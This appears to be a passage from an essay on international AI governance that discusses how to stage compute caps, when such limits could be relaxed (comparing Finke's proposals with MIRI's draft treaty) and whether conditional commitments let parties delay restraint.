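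The steps are also very uneven. The first three mostly require governments to talk, disclose and experiment, while the fourth adds the training limits, chip consolidation and research restrictions. If the whole exchange put 12 units at risk, the steps might account for 1, 1, 1 and 9. If cooperation were worth 5, the parties would complete the first three steps on good terms and stop before the fourth, because it would put more at risk than cooperation was worth.

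They could divide that stage further. Each side might move a tenth of its chips into monitored facilities, wait for inspectors to confirm it, and then move the next tenth. This would protect both sides from giving up too much too early, but the chips not yet moved could still be used for a secret training run, so the parties would have to work quickly.

### When may the limits be relaxed?

If a cap is meant to be temporary, the parties also need to know when it should end. Finke examined a range of earlier arms control and environmental agreements and found that none sets out criteria for ending the whole treaty. They mainly deal with a state that wants to leave before the treaty has achieved its purpose.

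Finke compares seven ways of deciding when to raise a compute cap. Accuracy here means how well a condition reflects whether the risk has fallen.

| Condition for relaxing the cap | Accuracy | Precedent | Verifiability | Respect for sovereignty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Society and researchers are better prepared | High | Low | Medium | Medium |
| AI has caused no incidents | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
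| A global AI development project exists | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| None stated | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| A set number of years has passed | Low | High | High | Medium |
| A party cites extraordinary events | Low | Medium | Low | High |
| Parties specify the condition later | Not rated | Medium | Not rated | High |

No option scores well on every criterion. Preparedness, which includes safety research and society's ability to cope with AI, is the most accurate, but experts don't agree on how much progress would be enough. Incidents are easier to count, but Finke points out that someone who wanted to keep the cap could cause them deliberately. A few years without incidents under a cap are also weak evidence of what would happen if the cap were lifted, so the "medium" rating for accuracy seems too high.

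Finke recommends starting the restrictions at once and leaving the conditions for later. The parties would set up an organisation to propose conditions covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe harm to society. The parties would have five years to agree on the conditions. If they failed, they could agree to a two-year extension or let the agreement end. The ozone negotiators also began with research, but they postponed the restrictions, which Finke considers too slow for AI.

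Under this plan, a government that wants to be free of the cap can reject every proposal for five years and then refuse the extension. Developers who expect that outcome could use the last year to prepare for very large training runs. Finke recognises this danger in fixed time limits. Finke also suggests that the next phase might begin once only some signatories agree, which would reduce the power of a single objector.

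MIRI's draft has the opposite default. It lasts indefinitely, and weakening it requires consensus on an Executive Council whose initial members are the United States and China. Possible conditions for lifting the limits include a safety research field with years of proven success, agreement that its methods work, strong controls on misuse, and a monitored global project. Any council member could keep the limits in place by remaining unconvinced, even after most experts thought it safe to lift them. In both plans, the government that prefers the default has no reason to compromise. People who fear extinction will probably accept the risk of a cap that lasts too long, but people who expect great benefits from AI probably won't.

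### Do conditions give everyone an excuse to wait?

A critic of conditional promises can point to Iran again. In early 2021, President Biden wanted to restore the nuclear deal, and Iran's government said it did too. Biden wanted Iran to return to the deal's limits before he lifted sanctions, but Iran wanted the sanctions lifted first. Months of talks about the sequence and other disputes failed to restore the deal. An AI company or government that doesn't want to slow down can use a condition in the same way, by promising restraint only after everyone else has shown it.

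The usual objection to unconditional restraint is that it can reward the least cautious. The MIRI Technical Governance Team, which strongly favours a halt, makes this point about its own proposal. If only some countries join, the most responsible ones slow down while the reckless continue. Early members also pay more, because they have more outsiders to monitor and fewer partners to share the cost. A small country therefore has a good reason to wait for others to join.

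The team proposes making membership worthwhile whatever other countries do. Members would have access to the coalition's computing clusters for permitted work, and richer members would help poorer ones with the costs. Members would refuse to sell chips to outsiders and might also ban imports of outsiders' AI services. The largest countries would join early and pay for most of the monitoring. This could work well on countries that depend on trade with the United States or China, but it offers no way to get those two to start.

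A and B could use an entry condition, where A ratifies a cap that takes effect automatically on the day B ratifies it. A promise to consider a cap once B has one would leave A free to wait. With the entry condition, A risks nothing by going first, and B can no longer say that A is holding back. B's remaining excuse is doubt that A will comply, which verification can address in a way that more promises can't.

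The critic's argument is stronger for small steps. A country gives up little by opening a secure channel, publishing how it tests models or admitting evaluators to some of its companies, and its rivals gain little if it does so alone. Anthropic committed to evaluators without waiting for OpenAI, and OpenAI followed. Nobody has yet shown that moving first would work for a compute cap, where the first company or country to act might lose its position before anyone matched it.
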